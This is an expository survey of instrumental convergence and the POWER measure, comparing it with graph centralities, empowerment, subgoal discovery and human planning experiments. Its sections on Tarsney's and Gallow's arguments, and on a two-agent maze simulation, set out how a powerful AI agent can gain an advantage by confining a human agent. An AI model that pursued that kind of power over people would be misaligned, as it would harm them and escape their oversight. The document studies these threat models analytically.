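An average over goals, like POWER, produces a complete ranking only because it fixes the goal distribution. If the four values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, both positions are worth exactly 0.6 on average, and a slight change in the mix of goals would make one worth more than the other. Centralities also rank every pair of positions, without using a goal distribution, so Tarsney's result limits them too.

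The problem is smaller in two cases. In the first, the result of every move is certain and only the final outcome matters. The number of reachable outcomes then ranks all positions, and Tarsney's results imply that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more. Chance and delay make this count unreliable. The second case is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly all agents would find that attractive, unless gaining it required too great a sacrifice or they already expected to do very well without it. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be informative about an AI system with a good chance of such power, but is relatively uninformative about one that has to live among many strong rivals.

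### More choices without more safety

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He assumes that an agent's desires for different possible worlds are independent, and symmetric around the same average. In a one-off choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance (if the desires are normally distributed), towards keeping one's present desires (in many decisions), and towards acts that allow more choices later.

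The last of these is closest to POWER. If an agent can take the first of five prizes or wait for another, it compares the first prize with the best of the other four, so it waits with probability 4/5. Gallow includes the agent's own choices in the description of each world, because a real agent may care about how it gets a result. This description resembles the action log, but the bias remains because taking a prize ends the game, so the tree doesn't branch equally everywhere.

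A preference for options can lead an agent away from survival, even though survival is on Bostrom's list. Gallow imagines an agent that can either accept a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is likely to play. In a simplified version with one round, an agent that plays dies with probability 1/6 and otherwise picks from four outcomes. If all outcomes, including death, have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, playing is worth 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 3/4 on average, so the agent plays 75% of the time.

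Gallow also distinguishes between the value of having something and whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he might fail. High POWER likewise doesn't mean that a state is worth pursuing, as the trade-school example showed.

### Putting the goals into the measures

If the ranking depends on the mix of goals, a forecaster who knows something about that mix should use it. In a reversible world with one goal, where the agent can stay in any state, let w(g) be the probability that the goal is g. The earlier derivation then gives

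POWER(s) = w(s) + Σ w(g) γ^(d(s, g) − 1), summed over all states g other than s.

This is a goal-weighted form of decay centrality. For γ close to 1, the best state is the one with the smallest sum of w(g) × (d(s, g) − 1) over the other states, which is closeness with weighted distances. (The current state counts no more than a neighbouring one because POWER leaves out the current reward.)

For betweenness, the weights belong to pairs. If q(s, t) is the probability that an agent starts at s and has t as its goal, its probability of passing through v is

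Σ q(s, t) × g(s, t; v) / g(s, t), summed over all pairs of other nodes.

Suppose the goal on the original kite is Jane with probability p, and the remaining probability is divided equally among the other nine nodes. The table gives POWER at γ = 0.9 and the probability that the agent passes through each of Heather and Ike if it is equally likely to start at any node other than its goal. Trips that start or end at a node count toward the total but not as passing through it, so Heather's figure at p = 10% is 31%, not 39%.

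| Chance that the goal is Jane | POWER: Fernando | POWER: Heather | POWER: Ike | Passes through Heather | Passes through Ike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.951** | 0.940 | 0.885 | **31%** | 18% |
| 30% | 0.920 | **0.931** | 0.911 | **41%** | 34% |
| 50% | 0.888 | 0.922 | **0.936** | **52%** | 49% |
| 70% | 0.857 | 0.913 | **0.962** | 62% | **65%** |

Fernando and Garth tie for the most POWER until p reaches about 20%, then Heather has the most, and from about 42% Ike does. Doubling the chance of one remote goal is thus enough to reverse the order of Fernando and Heather. Ike overtakes Heather as the most likely waypoint only when p exceeds 13/22, or about 59%. Between 42% and 59%, Ike is the best place to wait, but a traveller is still most likely to pass through Heather.

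Weights can also undo the effect of splitting Jane's position into eight spots. If each spot has a probability of 1/80, so that the room keeps its original 1/10, every node's POWER is the same as on the old map. The chance of passing through each node is also unchanged if the start and the goal are drawn independently with these probabilities.

Plain eigenvector centrality depends only on the edges, so it can't account for how often each node is the goal. It ranks Diane first on the old map and Ike first on the new one, whether the goal is Jane 10% or 70% of the time.

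## Simulations: where power lies in gridworlds and large graphs

Researchers have used computers to map where an agent has the most control in worlds too large to work out by hand. One group measured empowerment and compared it with closeness centrality. Another measured POWER, first for one agent and then for two agents sharing a maze.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's next n actions can change what it later observes. The agent's choice of n actions, A, is treated like a message sent through the world, and the observation at the end, S, is what comes out. The mutual information I(A; S) is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces the uncertainty about the observation. A state's empowerment is the largest value that any way of choosing the actions can achieve:

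E(s) = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions for A.

The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to pick between two equally likely outcomes.

If the world is deterministic and the agent observes the whole state, its actions determine the outcome, so I(A; S) equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. In the kite, where the agent can also stay put, one-step empowerment is log₂ 7 (2.81 bits) at Diane and log₂ 2 (1 bit) at Jane. Four-step empowerment is 3.32 bits at every node, because the agent can get from any node to any other in at most four steps.

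### Empowerment and closeness on large graphs

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *On Preferred States of Agents*, compared empowerment with closeness in two worlds. The first is an infinite grid containing an agent and a box. The agent can stand still or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and walking into the box pushes it one cell further. Each state consists of both positions. Starting with the agent on top of the box, they followed every possible sequence of 30 actions to build a graph of 419,121 states. They calculated closeness on this graph, along with 3-, 5- and 7-step empowerment for the states in which the box had not moved.

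They found a strong correlation between empowerment and closeness wherever the agent could reach the box within n steps. Agents nearer the box could bring about more states and had higher closeness. Outside that range, empowerment was flat, so with n = 5, an agent six steps from the box gets the same score as one a hundred steps away. With n = 7, the flat region begins farther out. In one of their five-step maps, empowerment ranges from 5.92 to 7.79 bits. The lower figure is about the base-2 logarithm of 61, the number of cells within five steps on an open grid, and the higher corresponds to about 221 states.

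The agent did best when it started on top of the box, but it can't climb back up once it has stepped off. That state therefore can't be a target for agents that start anywhere else.

The second world is a scale-free graph, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Anthony and colleagues built it by adding nodes one at a time until there were 400,000, linking each new node to three existing ones with a preference for well-connected nodes. They computed n-step empowerment for n from 2 to 7. Among nodes with high closeness, two-step empowerment correlated strongly with closeness, and three-step empowerment correlated more strongly. With larger n, the agent could reach nearly every node from nearly anywhere, so empowerment approached its ceiling of log₂ 400,000, or 18.6 bits, and the correlation weakened among the most central nodes.

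*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes both problems in a world of 100 cells. The one-step map has only five different values, because the agent has at most five possible outcomes, while the 100-step map shows log(100) everywhere. The paper leaves how to choose the number of steps, n, as an open research question. Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest n and raising it until differences appear.

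The correlation is less surprising than it may sound. Let B(s, n) be the number of states within n steps of s, including s itself, in a connected graph of N states. The total distance from s to all other states is

(N − B(s, 0)) + (N − B(s, 1)) + (N − B(s, 2)) + …

because a state at distance d is missing from exactly the first d counts. For Fernando in the kite this gives 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Closeness thus combines the counts for every horizon, and empowerment uses the count for one. POWER with a single random goal, which ranks states by decay centrality, combines them too, with less weight on longer horizons. The three measures should agree well if n is a horizon at which the counts differ a lot between states.

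Anthony and colleagues show the correlation in scatter plots but don't give a coefficient. They chose closeness because it seemed conceptually nearest to empowerment, and they did not test betweenness or eigenvector centrality.

### A proof, and its limits

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work had shown only correlations between empowerment and centrality, and proves a formal link. Its version of empowerment differs from the original in two ways. The agent chooses among "skills", policies that can react to what happens, instead of fixed sequences of actions. The observation comes at a random time, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, instead of after exactly n steps. The random stopping time removes the fixed horizon that Turner and colleagues objected to, although someone still has to choose γ.

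Each skill gives a probability distribution over the states where the agent might be when time runs out. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all these distributions. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution predicts samples from another. A state has high empowerment if the agent can produce very different futures from it. Empowerment is a kind of centrality, but not one of the four standard measures.

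They also mapped empowerment in small gridworlds. In an open 5×5 grid, the middle cell scored highest. In an 8×8 grid divided by a wall with a doorway, the high scores at γ = 0.5 were at the doorway and in the middle of each half, and at γ = 0.95 they were near the doorway. In a third grid, where a key opened additional areas, the agent fetched the key before going to the centre. A centrality calculated from the floor plan alone would not account for the key, so the state graph has to distinguish between standing in the centre with the key and without it.

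A doorway is a poor test for distinguishing closeness from betweenness, because both measures rank it and the cells beside it almost equally. Take two 3×3 rooms joined by a single doorway cell that opens onto the middle of a side in each room. The doorway has the highest closeness, with a total distance of 48, compared with 49 for the cells just inside it. Those cells have the highest betweenness, at 85 out of a possible 153 pairs, compared with 81 for the doorway. If one cell is the goal, the decay-centrality formula gives the doorway the most POWER only when γ is above about 0.86. A less patient agent has more POWER inside one of the rooms, where it has more neighbouring cells.

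Ji and colleagues also asked whether empowerment indicates how well an agent can adapt to a reward function that it learns later, which is close to what POWER measures. They prove that high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of adaptation in worlds with a finite number of states and no bias towards particular rewards. But a state with higher empowerment can still have less POWER. For example, one starting state might lead reliably to either of two terminal states. From another, the agent might be able to aim for any of three terminal states, reaching its target 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second 0.66 bits, but with independent uniform rewards, the second has slightly more POWER (0.675 against 0.667).

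(This adapts an example of theirs in which the agent hits its target 23 times out of 30, or about 77%. They scale rewards up in the world with three terminal states. With uniform rewards on the same scale, the first state would keep a very small lead in POWER.)

They give two more ways the measures can differ. If goals favour some states over others, the agent may have great control over things that no likely goal depends on. And if space is continuous, a tiny region can contain any number of distinct states, so empowerment can grow without limit even though a smooth reward is almost the same throughout the region. The second case resembles the earlier example, where Jane's position was split into eight spots.

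### Maps of POWER

Harris calculated POWER directly by drawing a reward for every state, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, working out the optimal policy, and averaging the results over many draws. The agent could move between neighbouring cells or stay where it was.

In a 3×3 grid, the centre had the most POWER, followed by the edges and then the corners. Decay centrality predicts this order for every γ. The centre's decay centrality exceeds an edge cell's by γ(1 − γ)(1 + 2γ), and an edge cell's exceeds a corner's by γ − γ⁴. Degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality give the same order, so we can't tell from this grid which measure predicts POWER best.

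The second map was a maze of 31 cells inside a 7×7 square. At γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and nearly equal for all cells of the same type. This is the ranking by degree that the theory predicts for impatient agents. As γ approaches 0, the formula gives 4/5 for a cell with three neighbours, 3/4 for a corridor cell and 2/3 for a dead end.

At γ = 0.99, the high values lay around a few cells near the middle of the whole maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of available moves. One is at least ten steps from the bottom right cell, while the other is never more than seven steps from any cell. A far-sighted agent has more POWER at the second. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the high values shifted from the local junctions to the middle. A larger map of 220 cells, laid out like a robot's face, showed the same contrast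 between short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

These results fit the derivation at both ends, with degree mattering at low γ and something like closeness at high γ. They are a useful check because the exact match with decay centrality holds only for a single goal, whereas here every cell had its own reward. They don't show that closeness is the best description of the far-sighted pattern, since Harris's comparison of junctions uses the longest distance to any cell and closeness uses the total distance. In the kite, longest distance would favour Heather, while total distance would favour Fernando and Garth.

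The maps also make the far-sighted differences look larger than they are, because each map's colours run from its lowest value to its highest, however small the gap. By Turner and colleagues' bound, neighbouring cells can differ in POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Since one cell is within seven steps of all the others, no two cells are more than 14 steps apart, and no two can differ by more than 0.14. The actual gap is probably well below that, because an extra step through a cell with a random reward loses only about half as much on average as the bound allows. Harris's description of instrumental value as concentrating in fewer states is therefore true of the ranking, but an agent in a low-POWER part of the maze doesn't lose much.

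Harris adds in a footnote that POWER itself always rises with γ. That is true in these grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not in worlds where it can stay in only some states.

### A second agent in the maze

A direct extension of POWER to two agents would require each to act optimally given what the other does, and there may be several such combinations with different values. Harris and his co-author Simon Suo, who posts as simonsdsuo, avoided this problem by having the agents learn in turn. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, call them Agent H, for a human, and Agent A, for a powerful AI system. The procedure has three steps:

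1. Agent H learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while Agent A moves at random.
2. Agent H's policies are then frozen, and Agent A learns the best response to each of them for its own reward functions.
3. Each agent's POWER is its average value when both follow the policies they have learned.

The training order represents an AI system that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed by comparison. Agent H therefore never adapts to the trained Agent A, and its POWER measures how well its earlier policies work in an environment that Agent A now dominates.

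Harris and Suo gave the agents unrelated reward functions and looked at how their POWER varied across all combinations of positions. A negative correlation between the two agents' POWER means that situations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They then repeated the simulation but did not let the agents occupy the same cell.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
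|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, which they call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". This is partly because they gave each combination of positions its own random reward, so when Agent A moves, the rewards available to Agent H change as well. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, agents that could share cells would not have affected each other, and the correlation in the middle column would have been exactly zero. Their choice is reasonable for agents with preferences about the state of a shared world, but the result shouldn't be extended to agents that care only about their own affairs.

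The rule against sharing cells had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents lost options when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in staying apart. In one pair of situations, Agent H stayed in the same place while Agent A was either beside it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When the agents could share cells, Agent H had more POWER with Agent A in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), where Agent A had fewer options. When they couldn't, Agent H had more POWER with Agent A at the junction (0.651 against 0.640).

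The rule let a far-sighted agent trap another. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner. Agent A had its highest POWER when Agent H was in one of two cells there and Agent A was two steps from the cell where it could block the exit. Agent H had unusually low POWER then. Harris and Suo noticed that this effect appeared rather suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they didn't publish data for the intermediate values.

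The mouth of the corridor is valuable here mainly because Agent A could go there. Harris notes that standing there would require Agent A to give up its own options, which it prefers to keep in this case. He compares this to negotiation, where being able to commit to an offer can be worth more than committing. In bargaining experiments, people also gain advantages from being able to shut others out.

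No centrality measure computed on the floor plan would reveal this, because the value of the position depends on where the other agent is. Betweenness measures something related. A cell that cuts two of the 31 cells off from the rest lies between at least 56 of the 435 pairs of other cells, or 13%, but many ordinary corridor cells may score at least as high. The blocking position matters because it is a dominator for an agent in the dead end, meaning that every route out passes through it. In the kite, an agent at Heather could confine another at Ike or Jane in the same way, but could not confine anyone in the dense group.

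Harris says these conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. The published cases are a handful out of hundreds of simulations. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how Agent A behaved while Agent H was learning, and all the published results use random movement. The published cases show that one agent can gain instrumental value from being able to confine another, but not how common this is.

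### The missing comparison

None of these studies ranked all four centralities against POWER on the same graphs. Anthony and colleagues tested closeness against empowerment, and Harris and Suo calculated no centralities. Ji and colleagues came closest, but their proof concerns a new kind of centrality. The tools for a direct test exist, since Gladstone AI has released POWERplay, the program that produced the POWER maps, and standard graph libraries calculate the centralities.

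As a very small version of the test, the table below compares rankings of the kite's ten nodes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. POWER is for a single random goal, and tied nodes share the average of their ranks.

| Measure | POWER, γ = 0.1 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | **0.99** | 0.93 | 0.89 |
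| Closeness | 0.90 | **0.95** | **1.00** |
| Eigenvector | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Betweenness | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two-step empowerment | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

(The 1.00 is rounded up from 0.997, because Diane and Heather have equal closeness but Diane has slightly more POWER.) Degree correlates best with POWER for the most impatient agent, and closeness does for the other two. Betweenness has the lowest correlation of the four measures for every agent, though it is still clearly positive. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a measure ranks the node with the most POWER first. At γ = 0.5, closeness has the highest correlation with POWER but ranks Fernando and Garth first, ahead of Diane, who has the most POWER.

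Ten nodes are far too few to generalise from, and Krackhardt's kite is well known because different centrality measures rank different nodes highest in it. A proper test would need many larger graphs, including some with one-way moves and terminal states, where closeness and eigenvector centrality should in theory do much worse. It would also need data on which states agents with known goals pass through, because a comparison with POWER alone will always favour measures that identify good states to wait in.

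## Experiments: the intermediate points that learning programs and people choose

Experiments supply some of the missing data on the states that agents pass through. Learning programs improve faster when they first learn to reach certain intermediate states, and researchers have asked people planning a route where they would stop on the way. Betweenness is a good predictor of both the helpful states and the stops people choose. But in experiments where people bargain with their neighbours in a network, the usual centrality measures identify the wrong position.

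### Subgoals for learning programs

A reinforcement learning program starts with no information about its environment. If the only reward lies at a distant goal, the program may search for a long time before it finds any. Subgoal discovery is meant to shorten this search. The program picks useful intermediate states, learns a skill for reaching each one, and adds these skills to its ordinary actions. A skill consists of a rule for acting, a set of states where the program may start using it, and a condition for stopping.

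Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways of picking the states. In 2001, McGovern and Barto looked for states that were common in successful attempts at a task and rare in failed ones. A year later, Stolle and Precup looked for states that a program visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. Their method comes close to directly measuring where agents with different goals converge, but the program has to solve all those tasks before it can use the states it finds. Other methods divide the state graph into densely connected regions and use the states that link them.

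Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, argued that a doorway is useful because it lies between many starting points and destinations, and that dividing the graph into regions captures this only indirectly. Their subgoals are the local peaks of betweenness, states that score higher than their immediate neighbours. Heather is the only such peak in the kite. They also allow some pairs of states to count for more than others, depending on the reward function or on the probabilities of different reward functions, which gives the goal-weighted betweenness described earlier.

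In their gridworld of two rooms joined by a doorway, the peaks are the cells on either side of the doorway, as in the earlier example with smaller rooms. If each room has m cells, the doorway lies between m² pairs, each with one cell from each room. A cell next to the doorway lies between m² − 1 pairs, each with one of the m − 1 other cells in its room and one of the m + 1 cells beyond it (the doorway and the other room). It also lies on some shortest paths within its own room, so its total is usually higher than the doorway's.

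Some subgoals were not places. In one test world, a taxi on a 5×5 grid had to collect and deliver passengers. The peaks in betweenness included reaching the passenger, arriving at the destination with the passenger aboard, and two narrow points on the map. Another test world was a playroom with a light switch, a music button, a bell and a toy monkey. Its state graph fell into six clusters, one for each combination of light, music and the monkey's mood, and betweenness peaked at the states that linked neighbouring clusters. The program could press the music button only when the light was on, so switching on the light was a minor convergent instrumental target.

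Şimşek and Barto then tested whether these subgoals helped by comparing three programs. One had only the ordinary moves, one also had skills for reaching the betweenness peaks, and one had the same number of skills for reaching randomly chosen states. All three used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every move. In the two-room world, the playroom, and a grid with a single long-range shortcut, each program attempted 100 tasks with random starts and goals. The betweenness skills greatly reduced the number of steps needed. Random skills sometimes helped too, but much less. The results in the taxi world were similar.

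Şimşek and Barto also tried noughts and crosses, counting only paths that ended in a win. The highest-scoring position gave the player two ways to set up a fork, which threatens two winning moves at once. A skill for reaching fork positions improved the program's results, but this is weaker evidence than the other tests because they could not find a meaningful random skill to compare it with, and they set the fork skill's initial estimated value high so that the program would use it often.

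The control with random skills shows that the choice of subgoal matters, but not that betweenness is better than other centralities, because Şimşek and Barto did not test any others.

### Rival measures

*Automatic skill acquisition in Reinforcement Learning using connection graph stability centrality* (2010) proposes a new centrality measure for finding bottlenecks and reports that skills based on it worked better than skills based on closeness or betweenness, both in a two-room grid and in the taxi world. *Automatic Skill Acquisition in Reinforcement Learning Using Graph Centrality Measures* combines this measure with co-betweenness, which concerns the shortest paths that run through both of two given nodes. It reports significantly better learning on several benchmark problems.

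Two tasks are too few to rank the measures with much confidence, and a doorway between two rooms usually scores high on both closeness and betweenness. Small details of how a method turns scores into skills could therefore decide which measure does better.

Eigenvector centrality has also been used to find subgoals. *A novel graphical approach to automatic abstraction in reinforcement learning* (2013) presents two methods, one based on eigenvector centrality and the other on spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors to group states. It also presents a way to remove skills whose benefits don't justify keeping them, and reports significant improvements in learning on various problems.

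This is surprising if the aim is to find doorways. In the earlier example of two 3×3 rooms joined by a doorway cell, eigenvector centrality is highest at the centre of each room. The doorway's score is about 63% of that, lower than that of every cell in the middle of a room's side. Either the method does more than pick the highest scores, or skills for reaching the middle of a well-connected region also help a program learn.

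Researchers have since moved away from calculating centralities on a complete graph. Klissarov and colleagues point out that most bottleneck methods need an explicit list of states and moves, which makes them hard to use in large or continuous worlds. They add that, with some exceptions, researchers don't have a good understanding of how aiming for bottlenecks contributes to larger objectives such as collecting more reward or planning faster.

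### What faster learning shows

If skills for reaching a state speed up learning, the state is a useful subgoal for a program that is still learning its environment. This doesn't show that optimal agents converge on that state. An optimal agent gains nothing from skills, because it can already make every move in them. Adding skills to an environment therefore leaves every state's optimal value and POWER unchanged.

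The kite shows how large the effect on a beginner can be. Suppose an explorer starts at Carol and picks at random among the available edges until it reaches its goal. Now suppose it also has one skill, which it is as likely to choose as any single edge and which takes it along a shortest path to a particular node. The table gives the average number of steps to two goals.

| Available choices | Carol to Jane | Carol to Diane |
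|---|---|---|
| Edges only | 86.3 | 4.5 |
| Edges and a skill for reaching Heather | **42.2** | 9.0 |
| Edges and a skill for reaching Diane | 269.2 | **2.4** |
| Shortest path | 4 | 1 |

The skill for reaching Heather halves the search for Jane, saving 44 steps, and doubles the search for Diane, adding only 4.5. The skill for reaching Diane triples the search for Jane because it keeps returning the explorer to the dense group. Klissarov and colleagues warn that badly matched skills can make exploration much worse, and here the badly matched skill is the one for reaching Diane, the node with the highest degree and eigenvector score. An agent that knows the map takes four steps to Jane in every case.

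Good subgoals for exploration don't have to be central. One family of methods represents the state graph as a table called the Laplacian and uses its eigenvectors to find states that are far apart. Klissarov and colleagues describe a version called covering options, which creates a single skill from the second eigenvector to reduce the time a random explorer needs to visit every state. In the kite, the second eigenvector of the simplest form of the Laplacian has Jane at one extreme and Andre, Beverley, Carol and Ed at the other. Jane is the least central node on the map, but a skill for reaching her is useful because random exploration rarely gets there.

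The betweenness experiments still have some bearing on convergence. Their tasks had random starts and goals, so optimal routes often passed through the states where betweenness peaked. That follows from the definition of betweenness. The experiments added the finding that a learner can exploit these states and can find them without having the whole map.

Şimşek and Barto demonstrated this last point with a program that walked at random for 40,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps, it drew a graph of its latest moves and noted the local peaks of betweenness. A state became a subgoal if it appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a peak in at least 20% of them. The method found the doorways in a world of six rooms. In an open grid where leaving some squares carried a hundred times the penalty of leaving others, it also found the gaps between the high-penalty squares, which worked as doorways.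 A method that only looked for weakly connected regions could not find these gaps.

### Where people plan to stop

People also break journeys into stages. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) propose in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that people do this to make planning easier. In their model, a good set of subgoals keeps routes short and reduces the time a search method needs to find them, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make.

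To see why this could favour waypoints, suppose that each additional step triples the number of routes to consider. Planning all four steps from Carol to Jane at once means considering 3⁴ = 81 routes. Planning from Carol to Heather, and then from Heather to Jane, means considering 3² + 3² = 18 routes. Using Ike as the subgoal takes 3³ + 3 = 30. Using Diane takes 3 + 3⁴ = 84 and makes the journey a step longer. A subgoal helps most if it lies near the middle of a shortest path, and a node that lies on many shortest paths can help with many trips. Betweenness ignores how close a node is to the middle of a path, so Heather and Ike get equal credit for this trip.

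Correa and colleagues compared their model's predictions with those of other theories on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes. One version of the model used iterative deepening, which tries all routes up to a certain length and starts again with a higher limit if it fails. Its predictions correlated well with betweenness, although Correa and colleagues know of no proof that connects the two. When the model searched by random walk, its predictions resembled degree instead.

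They then tested people on 30 graphs, drawn at random from the 1,676 that had at least ten trips of three steps or more. Of the 952 people who finished, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably efficiently. Each person saw one graph, with its eight locations shown as icons in random order around a circle, so that distance on the screen was unrelated to the number of steps. While travelling, people saw only the links from their current location, but the whole map appeared after every four trips.

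Each person made 60 trips. Half were short trips between neighbouring locations, which evened out how often people visited each place. Without these, the locations with high betweenness would also have been the most visited, and people might have named them simply because they were familiar.

After the trips, people answered three kinds of question. For each of ten trips, they chose a location they would visit along the way (the implicit question). They then saw the same trips again and chose the location they would set as a subgoal, or clicked on the goal if they would set none (the explicit question). Finally, they answered one question that mentioned no trip: "which location would you choose to use for instant teleportation?"

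The table shows how well each theory predicted the answers. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the improvement in log-likelihood over random guessing, so higher is better.

| Predictor | Explicit | Implicit | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | **5,598** | **4,666** | **307** |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
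| Regions (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Regions (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| How often people had visited the location | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Degree | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| QCut | 1,504 | 1,236 | 1 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

(Breadth-first search examines locations in order of distance and never looks at one twice. The two region theories divide the map into parts and place subgoals at the borders. QCut also divides the map, using eigenvectors.)

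Betweenness fitted best on every question. It also best predicted which route people took when several were equally short. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use something like betweenness as a shortcut for estimating how much effort planning takes. They don't think people calculate it exactly, since that would require finding the shortest paths between all pairs of locations. How people might estimate it remains an open question.

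The statistics are large partly because each of the first two questions had 8,060 answers. With that many answers, a statistic of 5,598 means that betweenness raised the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the chosen location from 14%, the probability when guessing among seven options, to about 20%. Degree raised it to about 17%. Each theory gave a location the same score for every trip, even though a location that is ideal for one trip may be useless for another. A prediction based on each trip's start and goal, like the dependency scores for Carol and Jane, might well have done better.

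The link between answers and behaviour was also modest. Correa and colleagues looked at trips that had several equally short routes. The route a person took fitted their later answer to the explicit question about the same trip 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if people had chosen among those routes at random. People were still learning the map during the trips and answered the questions minutes later, so the true link may be stronger.

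Correa and colleagues tested neither closeness nor eigenvector centrality, which is a more serious gap for comparing centralities. Closeness could also predict people's choices well, since on one graph without an obvious bottleneck they describe the states that rank highly under both betweenness and their model as "close to many states". In graphs of eight nodes, the same location often scores well on both betweenness and closeness. The experiment shows that betweenness predicts people's stopping points better than degree does, but not how well closeness would predict them.

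### The teleportation question

The explicit and implicit questions are about a stop on a particular journey, which gives a measure of waypoints an advantage. The teleportation question is the most like asking people where they would want to be before they know their goal. If people read it that way, closeness centrality should predict their answers well, as it does where a patient agent would wait.

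The question can reasonably be read in several ways, and the best choice of place depends on the reading. Suppose all pairs of start and goal in the kite are equally likely. If teleportation means starting every trip from the chosen place, Fernando and Garth are again the best choice. If it means jumping there from anywhere without using a step, Fernando, Garth and Heather tie, each saving 64 steps over the 90 possible trips. If each jump takes one step, the best choice is Jane, who saves 25 steps, compared with 23 for Heather and 17 for Fernando. Jane is so far from most of the others that a direct connection to her saves more steps than one to anybody in the middle.

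People's answers reflected some of this ambiguity. Individual choices matched the overall pattern for their graph much less closely than on the other questions, with an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.71 for the explicit question. Some of the difference arises because each person answered the teleportation question only once. Betweenness was again the best predictor, but it raised the typical probability of the chosen location only from 12.5% to about 15%. This is weak evidence that people prefer waypoints even without a particular trip in mind, and they may instead have been looking for a good place to start from.

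### Bargaining with neighbours

In all these experiments, each traveller moves through the graph alone. When people compete, a position's value also depends on what their neighbours can do, and a well-connected position can be a poor one.

Cook, Emerson and colleagues (1983) studied this in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks*. Their participants could make deals only with people they were linked to. Two people could divide 24 points over a main link and 8 over any other link, and each person could take part in only one negotiation per round. One of the networks is a line of five people if only the main links are counted. The table gives the standard measures for this line, the POWER of each position for a single random goal, and the average points per deal.

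| Position | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness (of 6 pairs) | Eigenvector | POWER, γ = 0.9 | Points per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | **2** | **0.667** | **4** | **0.58** | **0.960** | 10.0 |
| Next to centre | **2** | 0.571 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.942 | **14.0** with the centre, **15.4** with an end |
| End | 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.888 | 8.6 |

The centre ranks first on every measure, although it ties with two other positions on degree. But the people next to the centre earned the most, and they took more than half of the points even in deals with the centre.

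The reason is that each main link includes exactly one of those two people, so at most two 24-point deals can be made per round. The centre and the two ends therefore compete for two partners, and at least one of them gets no such deal. Whoever misses out has a reason to accept a worse split next time, while the two people they compete for always have someone else to turn to.

Cook and colleagues also simulated larger networks, in which three positions surround the centre and each has one, two or three outer partners. In these networks, too, every main link involves a position next to the centre. The table gives the simulated profits of those positions, as reported in Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* (1987). The second column gives the number of other positions per position next to the centre.

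| Network | Competitors per position next to centre | Profit per deal with the centre | Profit per deal with an outer partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 people | 4 for 3, or 1.33 | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 5 people (the line) | 3 for 2, or 1.50 | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 10 people | 7 for 3, or 2.33 | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people | 10 for 3, or 3.33 | 19.34 | 20.00 |

Profits rise with the number of competitors, as this explanation predicts. Four networks with similar layouts can't establish a general rule, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that centrality brings power. The centre ranks first in all four by both closeness and betweenness.

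These experiments measured how well people did in each position, not which position they would choose. Someone who understood the game and could choose a position would take one next to the centre. POWER doesn't identify that position because it assumes a single agent whose moves nobody can refuse. The two-agent maze simulations pointed to the same limitation.

### A centrality that can count connections against a position

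Bonacich wanted one measure that would cover both these results and the older finding that the most central person in a communication network usually becomes its leader. He distinguished two kinds of network. When people pass on information, a well-informed neighbour is an asset, because one exchange leads to another. When people bargain over a deal that each can make only once, one exchange rules out another, and a neighbour with many other options is a liability. His measure gives node i the score

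c(i) = Σ [α + β c(j)], summed over the neighbours j of i.

The constant α only sets the overall scale. If β is 0, the score is proportional to degree. High-scoring neighbours raise a node's score if β is positive and lower it if β is negative. As β rises towards 1/λ, the ranking approaches that of eigenvector centrality.
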